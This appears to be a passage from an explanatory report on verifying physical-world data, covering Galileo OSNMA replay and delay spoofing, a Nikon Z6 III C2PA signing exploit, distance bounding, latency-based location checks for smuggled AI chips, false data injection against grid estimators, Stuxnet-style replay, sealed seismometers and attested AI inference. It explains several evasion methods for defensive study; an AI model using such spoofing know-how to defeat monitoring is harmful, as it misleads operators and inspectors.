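OSNMA, which became operational on July 24, 2025, can authenticate the time at which a signal left the satellite, but no satellite can sign the time at which the signal will reach a particular truck. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), OSNMA authenticates data but not ranging, meaning the distances that receivers calculate from arrival times. The service also doesn't guarantee that a computed position is authentic,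 and on its own it is only for uses where a failure couldn't injure anyone.

### Tests of replayed signals

In September 2023, engineers at Jammertest, a trial in Norway, could broadcast false navigation signals to receivers in the open air. *OSNMA*, by Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy, describes how a prototype receiver performed there. All three work for Hexagon, whose subsidiary NovAtel makes such receivers. The prototype raised an alert whenever the false signals contained invented navigation messages or altered OSNMA data. When the engineers rebroadcast genuine signals, it reported that the messages it could check were authentic, but it computed a false position.

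The same article shows that missing authentication doesn't prove an attack. OSNMA authenticated the messages 99.87% of the time on a rooftop in Calgary, but less than 79% of the time among the tall buildings downtown, because interruptions left the receiver without all the data it needed.

Replaying a whole recording can only make a truck compute the position where somebody made the recording. An attacker who delays each signal separately can make it compute other positions. In the road example, delaying only the west signal by 60 microseconds makes the truck at kilometre 12 compute kilometre 21, without anyone going there. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, built such a system from radio equipment costing less than $1,500. It received satellite signals near the target and retransmitted them with chosen delays, leaving the messages unchanged. The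 target receivers computed positions up to about 4,000 kilometres away.

Neither of those receivers checked signatures, so this wasn't a direct test of OSNMA. But the messages were genuine, and retransmitting them took less than 24 milliseconds, far less than the 30 seconds before OSNMA releases a key. A receiver that checked only the messages' authenticity and age would have had no reason to reject them.

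Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested commercial receivers that check OSNMA. A Septentrio receiver rejected a replay more than 30 seconds old. When the team also made the receiver's reference clock wrong, it accepted signals about 150 seconds old, and a u-blox receiver accepted signals more than two days old. The age check failed because it compared the signal's time with the receiver's clock, and both were wrong by the same amount.

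A wrong clock also breaks the protection for the message, because the keys for past periods are public. Wang and colleagues forged messages with valid tags and made the u-blox receiver report four positions of their choice, each within about 8 metres of the intended altitude. With their equipment, the attack worked reliably only within 4 metres. They recommend that receivers use an authenticated time source and reject implausible backward jumps. Those changes would restore OSNMA's guarantee about the message, but receivers would still accept a fast replay.

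### Authenticating the ranging signal

A receiver finds the arrival time using the satellite's spreading code, a very fast sequence of pulses that looks random. It generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the incoming signal, and the size of the shift gives the arrival time. In the open service these codes are public, so an attacker can generate a copy with any delay.

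Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will encrypt the code on one of its frequencies. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a receiver will be able to check the code without holding the secret that generates it. The receiver downloads short fragments of the code in advance, encrypted with future OSNMA keys, and records the satellite signal when those fragments are due. After the satellite discloses the OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts each fragment and checks that it appears in the recording at the expected delay. In the paper's simulator, which follows the public specifications, a fragment lasts 4 to 16 milliseconds and the receiver can check up to ten times a second.

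An attacker can't generate the encrypted code in advance, which makes it much harder to fake a separate delay for each satellite. But anyone can still record the whole signal, including the encrypted code, and replay it. *On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023) treats this as the only attack available against fully authenticated signals, and models it as the same error added to every distance. The equation for replayed signals implies that the receiver would then compute the recording antenna's position from authenticated messages and codes. Detecting the replay would require a clock accurate enough to reveal the extra delay, or another source of information about the receiver's position.

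The service isn't yet available to the public. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that testing with encrypted signals began on December 3, 2025, and that all but three of the satellites should carry them by the end of 2026. In Fernandez-Hernandez's timeline, initial service begins after 2027.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Cameras that sign their photographs have the same problem. Most follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose participants include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The camera attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, which can list the device that made the image, the time and place, and any later edits.

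On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that added this feature to its Z6 III. Nikon (2025) announced that the feature would enable users "to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that it did not prove this.

The Nikon Z6 III has a multiple-exposure mode that can merge a new shot with an earlier image from the memory card. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack photographed a graphic he had made, using a second Z6 III without the signing feature. He then used the signing camera to merge that photo with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the combined image, and a public checking tool accepted it, although everything visible in it came from the other camera. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug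 flying an aeroplane.

Horshack exploited a flaw in the processing stage, which treated an image from the memory card as though it had come from the camera's own sensor. This didn't require stealing the key or breaking the cryptography. Nikon can fix the flaw by refusing unsigned images in the multiple-exposure mode, or by not signing multiple exposures.

Signatures already in circulation are harder to deal with. Nikon suspended the service in September and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far, so honest photographs from those weeks also lost their value as proof. But the usual checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless someone changed their settings (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025).

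This was still a problem in 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues checked an AI-generated image that a Z6 III had signed (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). One of Adobe's tools reported the signature as valid and another company's tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation, which the paper dates to November 2025. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that it should be compulsory and that other methods would protect privacy better.

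They found further gaps in what the signatures cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro doesn't sign a photograph's location, so that photographers can remove it later, but this also lets anyone insert a false one. They could also replace a photograph's trusted timestamp without detection. Version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4 (April) addressed none of their remaining concerns.

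*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) shows that someone who takes full control of an Android phone can make it sign AI-generated images as its own photographs, even though the signing key never leaves the phone's protected chip.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a protected hardware path from a camera's image sensor to the signature. With this design, an image from a memory card or a compromised operating system should not be able to reach the signing key as if it were a new photograph. However, the photographer could still point the camera at a screen, and the camera would sign the resulting image.

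### Photographs of screens

Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Solutions to Deepfakes*, generated a synthetic image, displayed it, and photographed it with an app that follows the C2PA standard. The photograph passed the C2PA check. The app had no flaw for its developers to fix, because a camera had taken that photograph at that moment.

Under C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, checking a credential establishes only whether its statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are "free from tampering". A 2025 C2PA white paper says credentials don't indicate whether provenance data are "true". Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by supporters have sometimes overstated what credentials establish.

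A commentary in heise online's *Photo news* argues that photographing a screen achieves less than people often claim, because viewers also consider who took the picture, where and when. Few people would believe an unknown person's photograph of the US president taken from a monitor in a small village, while a well-known agency photographer's picture taken in front of the White House would be credible even without a signature. This is a good point about professional news photography, but checking the context gives less protection when the photographer is unknown, as with a bystander's picture of an accident. It also depends on details such as location, which an attacker may be able to change. On a Pixel 10 Pro, the attacker can edit the location afterwards, and replayed satellite signals can make any camera record a false one.

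Depth sensing is a more direct answer, because a screen is flat while most real scenes contain objects at different distances. A camera can estimate those distances by comparing views from two lenses or by timing pulses of light it sends out. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) suggests including this depth information in the signed record. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, as sold in December 2026, does something similar by checking still photographs for a real, three-dimensional subject "rather than a flat image displayed on a screen".

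This should stop the easiest version of the trick, but Vilesov and colleagues describe ways around it. A two-lens camera estimates depth from the differences between the lenses' views, so an attacker could show each lens a different picture, as a virtual-reality headset does for each eye. More advanced displays could also defeat methods that estimate depth from focus. Combining several kinds of sensor would force the attacker to imitate more properties of light at once, but would also make the camera more expensive.

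People also have honest reasons to photograph flat subjects such as documents, paintings and murals. A camera that wouldn't sign images of flat subjects couldn't produce a signed photograph of a contract. Vilesov and colleagues suggest labelling each image as two-dimensional or three-dimensional and letting viewers decide whether the label fits the subject. A viewer could reasonably reject a photograph of a street riot labelled two-dimensional, but the label wouldn't help with a photograph of a letter, because genuine and forged letters are both flat.

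A depth check also can't detect a staged scene or a false caption. Actors, props and a wrecked car all have depth, and so does a real flood that someone claims happened in another town. Sony notes that its service verifies how a photo was made, not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true".

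## What kinds of check can establish facts about the physical world?

A signature protects data only after it is signed, so a check on the physical world must also rely on something else that an attacker can't easily change. A verifier can time a signal, compare several instruments, disturb the surroundings and look for the response, or seal an instrument in place and send someone to inspect it. Each method replaces the assumption that a sensor is right with a different assumption that may be easier to defend.

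### Signal delay

In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a way to limit how far away a device can be, called distance bounding. It uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, the device answers with the help of its secret key, and the verifier measures the time in between. If $c$ is the speed of light, the device's distance $d$ satisfies

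$$d \le \frac{c\,(t_{\text{round trip}} - t_{\text{processing}})}{2}.$$

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives one millisecond after the challenge left, the two signals together travelled at most 300 kilometres, even if the processing took no time. The holder of the key is therefore within 150 kilometres of the challenger.

A device can appear farther away by waiting before it answers. It could appear nearer only by sending its answer before the challenge arrived, which it can't do if the answer depends on an unpredictable number in the challenge. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the key is near, but a slow answer doesn't show that the key is far away.

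The verifier has to know the shortest time in which anyone could compute the answer. Suppose it allows one millisecond for computing a signature, but an attacker's hardware needs only 0.2. The attacker can use the other 0.8 milliseconds for the signal's round trip, and so can be 120 kilometres farther away than the verifier calculates. Ordinary time limits are far too loose to limit distance usefully. The standard for contactless cards lets a card request almost five seconds to answer, which is long enough for a radio signal to travel to the Moon and back.

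Brands and Chaum reduced the processing to almost nothing by timing single bits:

1. The device chooses a list of secret random bits and sends a commitment to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit. The device immediately returns 0 if it equals the first secret bit and 1 if it doesn't, and the verifier times the reply. They repeat this for every bit on the list.
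3. The device reveals its secret bits and signs everything that the two sides exchanged.

An attacker near the verifier who relays messages to a distant device has to guess each reply, because the real one would arrive too late. With 32 one-bit replies, the chance of guessing them all is about one in four billion. But the protocol doesn't stop a distant device from giving its secret bits to an accomplice near the verifier, who answers the timed questions while the device supplies the signature afterwards. The bound therefore also requires that the device keep its secrets even from its owner.

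The speed in the formula has to be the fastest an attacker could achieve. If a system measures distance with ultrasound, an attacker can relay the signals most of the way by radio, which is almost a million times faster, and the device will seem much closer than it is.

If the chip in the truck's thermometer answered the depot within 100 nanoseconds, it would have to be within 15 metres of the depot. The dispatcher still couldn't conclude that the chip was in the truck with the vaccine, or that the probe was still attached to the chip. The response time only limits how far away the key can be, and everything else about the machine's surroundings has to come from other evidence.

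### Positions and colluding attackers

Several verifiers can combine their measurements to check a device's position. In 2009, Nishanth Chandran and colleagues proved that attackers can always defeat such a check if only its position identifies the device. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) says that the verifiers can't tell an honest device at the claimed position from several colluding devices elsewhere. The theorem applies to any protocol that uses ordinary, copyable messages, even if some mathematical problems are too hard for the attackers to solve.

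Two verifiers on a straight road are enough to show how the attack works. The west verifier stands at kilometre 0, the east verifier stands at kilometre 30, and a device claims to be at kilometre 12. The west verifier sends a random number $x$ and the east verifier sends $y$, timed so that both reach kilometre 12 at the same moment. An honest device there would combine the two numbers and send the result in both directions. Instead, one attacker waits at kilometre 9 and another at kilometre 15. The table counts time from the moment an honest device would have received both numbers.

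| Time | West attacker, km 9 | East attacker, km 15 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 µs | Receives $x$ and forwards a copy | Receives $y$ and forwards a copy |
| +10 µs | Receives $y$, computes the answer and sends it west | Receives $x$, computes the answer and sends it east |
| +40 µs | Answer reaches the west verifier | |
| +60 µs | | Answer reaches the east verifier |

An honest answer from kilometre 12 would take 40 microseconds to reach the western verifier and 60 to reach the eastern one, so both verifiers get the right answer exactly on time. More verifiers and harder calculations don't help, because the attackers can always copy what they receive and pass it on.

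Researchers have tried to escape this result by adding assumptions. Chandran and colleagues designed protocols that are secure if attackers can store only part of a very large message, an assumption that *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* calls hard to justify in practice. Researchers also tried quantum messages, because nobody can copy them perfectly. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) explains that attackers can break every such scheme in theory, but the general attacks need far too much entanglement (a kind of link between distant particles) to be practical.

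In practice, designers give the device a secret key that exists nowhere else. Colluding attackers without the key can't compute the answer, and forwarding the challenge to the device takes time. But the check depends on nobody extracting the key, and an owner with physical access and months to work has a good opportunity to try.

### Location checks for AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Officials would like chips to report their location, but satellite navigation is a poor choice because a chip's owner can replay or fake the signals. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, recommended measuring communication delays instead, which is less precise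 but harder to fake.

In a later design, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, landmark servers at known places send challenges to a chip, which signs its answers with a key installed at the factory. Most AI chips can't manage a network connection, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the signed messages. Each landmark measures about 20 round trips, keeps the fastest, and converts that delay into a distance using the delays it has observed between other landmarks. The system then finds the region that fits all the distances.

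The design cites research with typical errors under 100 kilometres. That accuracy would usually be enough to identify a chip's country, but the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, and the design calls for extra landmarks near such borders. The conversion from delay to distance is also a weaker guarantee than the speed of light, because it holds for about 95% of the observed delays. Some honest chips will therefore seem to be in the wrong place, and an attacker with an unusually direct connection may seem closer than they are. For this reason, the design flags a chip only after suspicious results over hours or days.

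Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used network delays to check the location of rented AI chips. They first timed connections from a server in Sofia to 30 distant landmarks. The tightest limit this put on the server's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, so Reykjavik passed the check as well as Sofia. They then had 169 volunteer-hosted probes around the world time their connections to the server. After they discarded one probe whose registered location was impossible, the remaining measurements placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The improvement came mostly from having more landmarks near the server.

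The distance calculation assumed that signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, the usual speed in optical fibre. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the host within 79 kilometres of the probe at that speed, or within about 118 kilometres at the full speed of light. A microwave link comes close to full speed, so only the larger limit is safe against a determined host.

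Alpay and Alpay also address relays, in which a machine at the approved site answers for a chip somewhere else. They fingerprinted each chip by measuring tiny differences in how fast it reads its memory, and recorded the fingerprint and the location evidence in one certificate. Contrary to their argument, this doesn't rule out relays, because the probes timed replies from a network port while a separate program measured the fingerprint. Hashing the two results together doesn't prove that they came from the same machine, so a host could answer the probes in Sofia and run the fingerprinting program on a chip in another country.

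In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose putting the fingerprint inside the timed exchange. They worry that a smuggler could extract a chip's key, leave it in a decoy at the approved site, and ship the chip. In their scheme, the challenge contains a random seed, and the chip runs a program whose result depends on the seed and on small manufacturing differences. In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

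Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which undermines the distance bound. If a smuggler made the program just 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would give light time to reach a chip 4,350 kilometres away and return. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the scheme fails if someone can speed up or simulate the program. A useful version would have to run much faster or take an extremely predictable time that nobody could shorten.

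By late 2026, companies were starting to use location checks despite these problems. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype for NVIDIA's H100 chip and says NVIDIA is developing a version that measures delays to its own servers. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

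The cost seems manageable. Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared delay checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends delay checks, with inspections to follow up suspicious results and a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. It also warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

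Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require some form of verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and delay checks among the options. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. The annual defence bill presented in December included language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

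The sceptics and supporters are partly discussing different goals. Engineers can clearly build a system that locates the chips of cooperative owners. But a smuggler can switch a chip off or disconnect it, and a missing answer could equally mean a broken chip or a strict firewall. CSET argues more modestly that unanswered or slow challenges give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. That seems right, even if the system can be fooled.

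### Several sensors and one state

Delay checks can't measure a temperature, but a depot could put three thermometers in the truck and see whether they agree. Operators of power grids do this on a much larger scale. They combine readings from thousands of meters to estimate the state of the grid, using the model

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of readings, $x$ is the unknown state, and $e$ is the measurement error. The matrix $H$ describes what each meter should read for any given state. If there are more readings than unknowns, operators can choose the estimate $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best, in the sense of making the sum of the squared differences as small as possible. They then compute the residual, which is the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain:

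$$\hat{x} = (H^T H)^{-1} H^T z, \qquad r = z - H\hat{x}.$$

An alarm goes off when the size of the residual, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, exceeds a limit. With three thermometers and one temperature, $H$ is a column of three ones and $\hat{x}$ is the average reading. In this example, the load is really at 9°C, the alarm limit is 0.5, and someone lowers one or more of the readings by 4°C.

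| Altered | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1, 8.9, 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 | No |
| One | 5.1, 8.9, 9.0 | 7.7 | −2.6, 1.2, 1.3 | 3.14 | Yes |
| Two | 5.1, 4.9, 9.0 | 6.3 | −1.2, −1.4, 2.7 | 3.27 | Yes |
| All three | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.0 | 0.14 | No |

When someone lowers all three readings equally, the residuals are exactly the same as without any interference. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this works for any $H$. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) sets out the reason. Suppose the attacker adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change to the state that the attacker would like the operator to believe in. The estimate becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

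$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r.$$

The altered readings are what untampered meters would have produced if the state had differed by $c$, so no consistency test can reject them.

In a power grid, the attacker can't simply lower every reading by the same amount. To fake higher demand in one town, the attacker would also have to alter the meters on the lines that supply it, by amounts that fit the grid's physics. Keeping the grid's layout secret doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that readings can pass the test whenever they fit the physical laws of the grid, even if the attacker lacks a detailed model of it.

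A better defence is to protect some of the meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes how operators can choose a set of meters to secure so that no undetectable attack can change the parts of the state they care about. In the truck, one thermometer that the attacker can't influence would be enough, because any shift in the other two would make them disagree with it.

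That would reveal the attack but not the true temperature. In the table, when someone lowers two readings, the one unaltered reading has the largest residual, so a dispatcher who discarded it would keep the two false readings.

Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi worked out how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate and still recover the true state. Their *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012, published in a journal in 2014) considers systems whose state changes over time and an attacker who can make $q$ of the sensors report anything. Without measurement noise, recovery is possible only if any two different histories of the system would give different readings on more than $2q$ sensors. If they differed on only $2q$, the attacker could corrupt half of those so that the readings fit both histories.

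Three identical thermometers all respond to any change in temperature, so the true temperature can be recovered even if one of them is corrupted. No system can tolerate the corruption of half or more of its sensors, and other systems tolerate less because some of their sensors don't respond to every change. *Linear system security* (2017) describes a system with seven sensors in which some changes affect only five. An attacker must corrupt five sensors to avoid detection, but corrupting three is enough to leave the operator unable to tell which readings are right.

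Using several sensors therefore replaces trust in one sensor with the assumption that most of the relevant sensors are right at the same time. Mathematics can determine how many failures are tolerable, but not how likely they are. Like oracles that republish the same feed, thermometers can share a source of error, such as a faulty software update or a calibration error across a whole batch.

Similar sensors can agree on a wrong reading even without an attacker. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measured the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa Airbus froze in nearly the same position in cold weather after take-off from Bilbao. Because those two agreed, the flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

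Sensors of different kinds are less likely to fail together than sensors of the same kind, and harder to fool together. The tachograph's second source of movement data is one example. A depot could compare its thermometer readings with the cooling unit's electricity use and with a chemical label that permanently changes colour when it gets too warm.

### A secret signal in the physical process

Comparing sensors also fails if all their readings pass through equipment that the attacker controls. Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, exploited this weakness. *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a 2013 analysis by the security consultant Ralph Langner, describes how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The replayed values had once been true, so they were consistent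 with each other and with the physics of a healthy plant.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed detecting such replays by giving the physical process something like a nonce, a technique engineers call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its normal commands. Live readings should show the process's response to that signal, while replayed readings would show its response to an earlier one.

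Each minute, the truck's controller could randomly make the cooling unit cool slightly less (+1) or slightly more (−1). Suppose a +1 makes the next reading 0.1°C higher than the controller's model of the truck predicts, a −1 makes it 0.1°C lower, and other disturbances typically move it by about 0.2°C. To look for the signal, the controller multiplies each reading's difference from the prediction by that minute's +1 or −1 and averages the results.

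| Minute | Secret signal | Live difference (°C) | Product | Replayed difference (°C) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | | +0.13 | | −0.03 |

Over time, the average should approach 0.1 for live readings and 0 for replayed ones. Six minutes are too few to tell them apart reliably, because the disturbances are larger than the signal, but over 100 minutes the disturbances mostly cancel out. If the controller raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.05, and the disturbances follow a normal distribution, it will detect about 98.7% of replays and raise a false alarm in about 0.6% of periods when the readings are live.

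Adding the signal makes the temperature slightly less steady. If the controller halves the signal to save energy and protect the load, and halves the alarm limit too, then after 100 minutes it will detect only about 89% of replays and raise false alarms in about 11% of periods without a replay. Restoring the original accuracy would take about 400 minutes of monitoring. In Mo and Sinopoli's standard model, the resulting loss in control performance is proportional to the signal's variance, so halving the signal cuts that loss to a quarter but makes detection take four times as long. A wait that long may be acceptable for a long journey but not for a centrifuge that can break within minutes.

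Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar later extended the method to sensors that report fabricated readings instead of replayed ones. They added a second test that checks whether the remaining disturbances are the expected size. For the linear systems they studied, they proved that if sensors keep passing both tests, the average power of any distortion in their readings must shrink to zero over time. In a laboratory trial with model cars, Kumar's group used the method to detect false position readings and stop the cars before they collided.

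The secret signal replaces trust in the sensor with three other assumptions. The attacker must not learn the signal in time to imitate its effects, the equipment must carry out commands as given, and the controller must have a good model of how the system responds. Stuxnet ran on the plant's industrial controllers, so it could have read any signal those controllers generated or passed on. To detect it, the plant would have needed separate equipment to add the signal and check the response.

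The same idea can protect sensors that send out their own signals, such as radar. In 2015, Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed in *PyCRA* that such a sensor briefly stop transmitting at random moments. If it still receives an echo, someone must be sending a false one. But a year later, another team showed that an attacker whose equipment reacts faster than the defender's can notice the pause and stop in time to avoid detection.

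A response to the secret signal shows that the cooling unit influences the probe. The check would expose a driver who had put the probe in a cup of ice water, since the water's temperature would barely change. It wouldn't expose a badly placed probe, such as one hanging in front of the cooling vent, which would respond even more clearly than one in the middle of the load.

### Sealed instruments and inspections

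Someone therefore still has to make sure the sensor is in the right place and stays there. Arms control negotiators faced this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union considered a ban on nuclear tests. Each side wanted to put unattended seismometers on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. The host country would control the surrounding land and the data lines, and would have a strong motive to replace a recording of an explosion with one of a quiet day.

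Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem and described the solutions in a 1988 article, *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy*. The designers put the seismometers and the equipment that authenticated their data in one package and sealed it deep in a borehole. The host could still cut the line, but it couldn't alter a message undetected. It would have to dig to reach the sensors or the key, and the seismometers would record the vibrations.

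The host also worried that the other side might use the station for spying. It wanted to read every message, so the designers couldn't simply encrypt the data. With public-key methods, the host could use the public key to read and check the messages but couldn't forge them. Simmons found a flaw in a related plan from 1978, under which the Soviet Union would have verified how many of 1,000 American silos held missiles without learning which ones. The signatures could have carried a few hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos.

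Sealing the sensor in a borehole replaces trust in the sensor with the assumption that people installed the right instrument correctly and that nobody has reached it since. Before sealing the hole, inspectors from the monitoring side would have to confirm that the agreed package was in it and in firm contact with the rock. If the package later sent a tamper alert or stopped transmitting, somebody would have to visit to find out why.

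Even a correct recording may not settle whether there was a nuclear test. Earthquakes and mining blasts also shake the ground, and a country can weaken the signal from a nuclear explosion by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. American tests in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s showed that a cavity could make the signal about 70 times weaker, so a seven-kiloton explosion would look like one of 100 tons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which hasn't entered into force, therefore combines a worldwide network of sensors with on-site inspections. If at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agree, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence such as radioactive gas.

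Most sensors are not protected by 100 metres of rock, so companies often rely on seals meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one person with ordinary tools could defeat most of them within minutes. A seal also helps only if somebody examines it and knows what a genuine one looks like.

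For the vaccine truck, a reasonable arrangement would be to seal a thermometer inside the load at the warehouse and have inspectors open some of the loads on arrival. Inspections can also show how often a load that reports "cold" is really warm, which was 2.6% in the earlier example of widespread tampering. If a share $p$ of these loads is warm and inspectors test $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one warm load is

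$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 2.6%, 114 inspections give a 95% chance of finding a warm load. If all 114 are cold, tampering on that scale is unlikely. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% with the same confidence would take about 1,500 inspections, so sampling is much better at revealing widespread cheating than rare cheating.

The calculation assumes that the people being inspected can't predict which loads inspectors will open. A driver who knows that inspectors work only on weekdays can deliver the warm loads on Sunday. Likewise, a company that knows the date of a chip audit can move the evidence beforehand, or bring smuggled chips back for the day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for listing "periodic" audits as an option without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

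## What can attestation prove about an AI model and its tests?

Sealed thermometers and inspections make it more likely that the AI dispatcher receives true readings, but somebody also has to check the dispatcher. Suppose the vaccine maker has approved one AI model for deciding which loads to accept, and the depot rents a server to run it. The server's owner could save money by substituting a smaller model, and the vaccine maker might never notice because it sees only the decisions.

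### Attested inference

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Most of a model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes. In attested inference, a trusted execution environment runs the model and signs a record of each answer:

1. The TEE starts, and the processor measures the serving code, the program that loads the model and answers requests.
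2. The serving code creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the attestation report.
3. The serving code loads the weights and checks their hash.
4. The user checks the report and sends an input, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it.
5. The serving code runs the model and signs the result with the private key.

If $h_W$ is the hash of the weights, $x$ the input and $y$ the output, the signature on each answer is

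$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(SK,\; h_W \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y)).$$

The third step is awkward because the launch measurement is already final when the weights arrive from disk. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, solves this by dividing the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and building a Merkle tree over them. The tree's root goes into the operating system's startup settings, which the launch measurement covers. The kernel then checks every block against the root as the serving code reads it. Checking a signature once, when the files arrive, would be simpler, but it would miss any changes a malicious hypervisor made to the disk afterwards. In Tinfoil's tests, the checks made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but they don't slow the model down once its weights are in the graphics processor's memory.

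The TEE itself also adds little overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, protected inference runs almost as fast as ordinary inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested an older chip, measured a fairly stable loss of throughput, and the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

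If the checks pass, and the usual assumptions of remote attestation hold, the user knows that this code ran these weights on this input and produced this output. One of those assumptions is that the graphics processor's attestation is sound, but the TEE.fail team defeated that attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the measurement must also be traceable to source code that somebody has audited and can rebuild.

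The signature doesn't prove that the model judges loads well or that its input was accurate. If a driver chilled the probe, the vaccine maker will receive a correctly attested decision to accept a warm load. The signature also doesn't show what runs elsewhere, so the depot could keep another model on an unattested server and act on that model's decisions.

The depot could also submit the same load to the approved model repeatedly. Many models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can vary. If a borderline load has a 10% chance of acceptance on each attempt, ten attempts give the depot about a 65% chance of getting at least one signed acceptance. The vaccine maker can prevent this by supplying the seed for the model's random choices, so that the same input always gives the same answer.

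### Model signing and weight hashes

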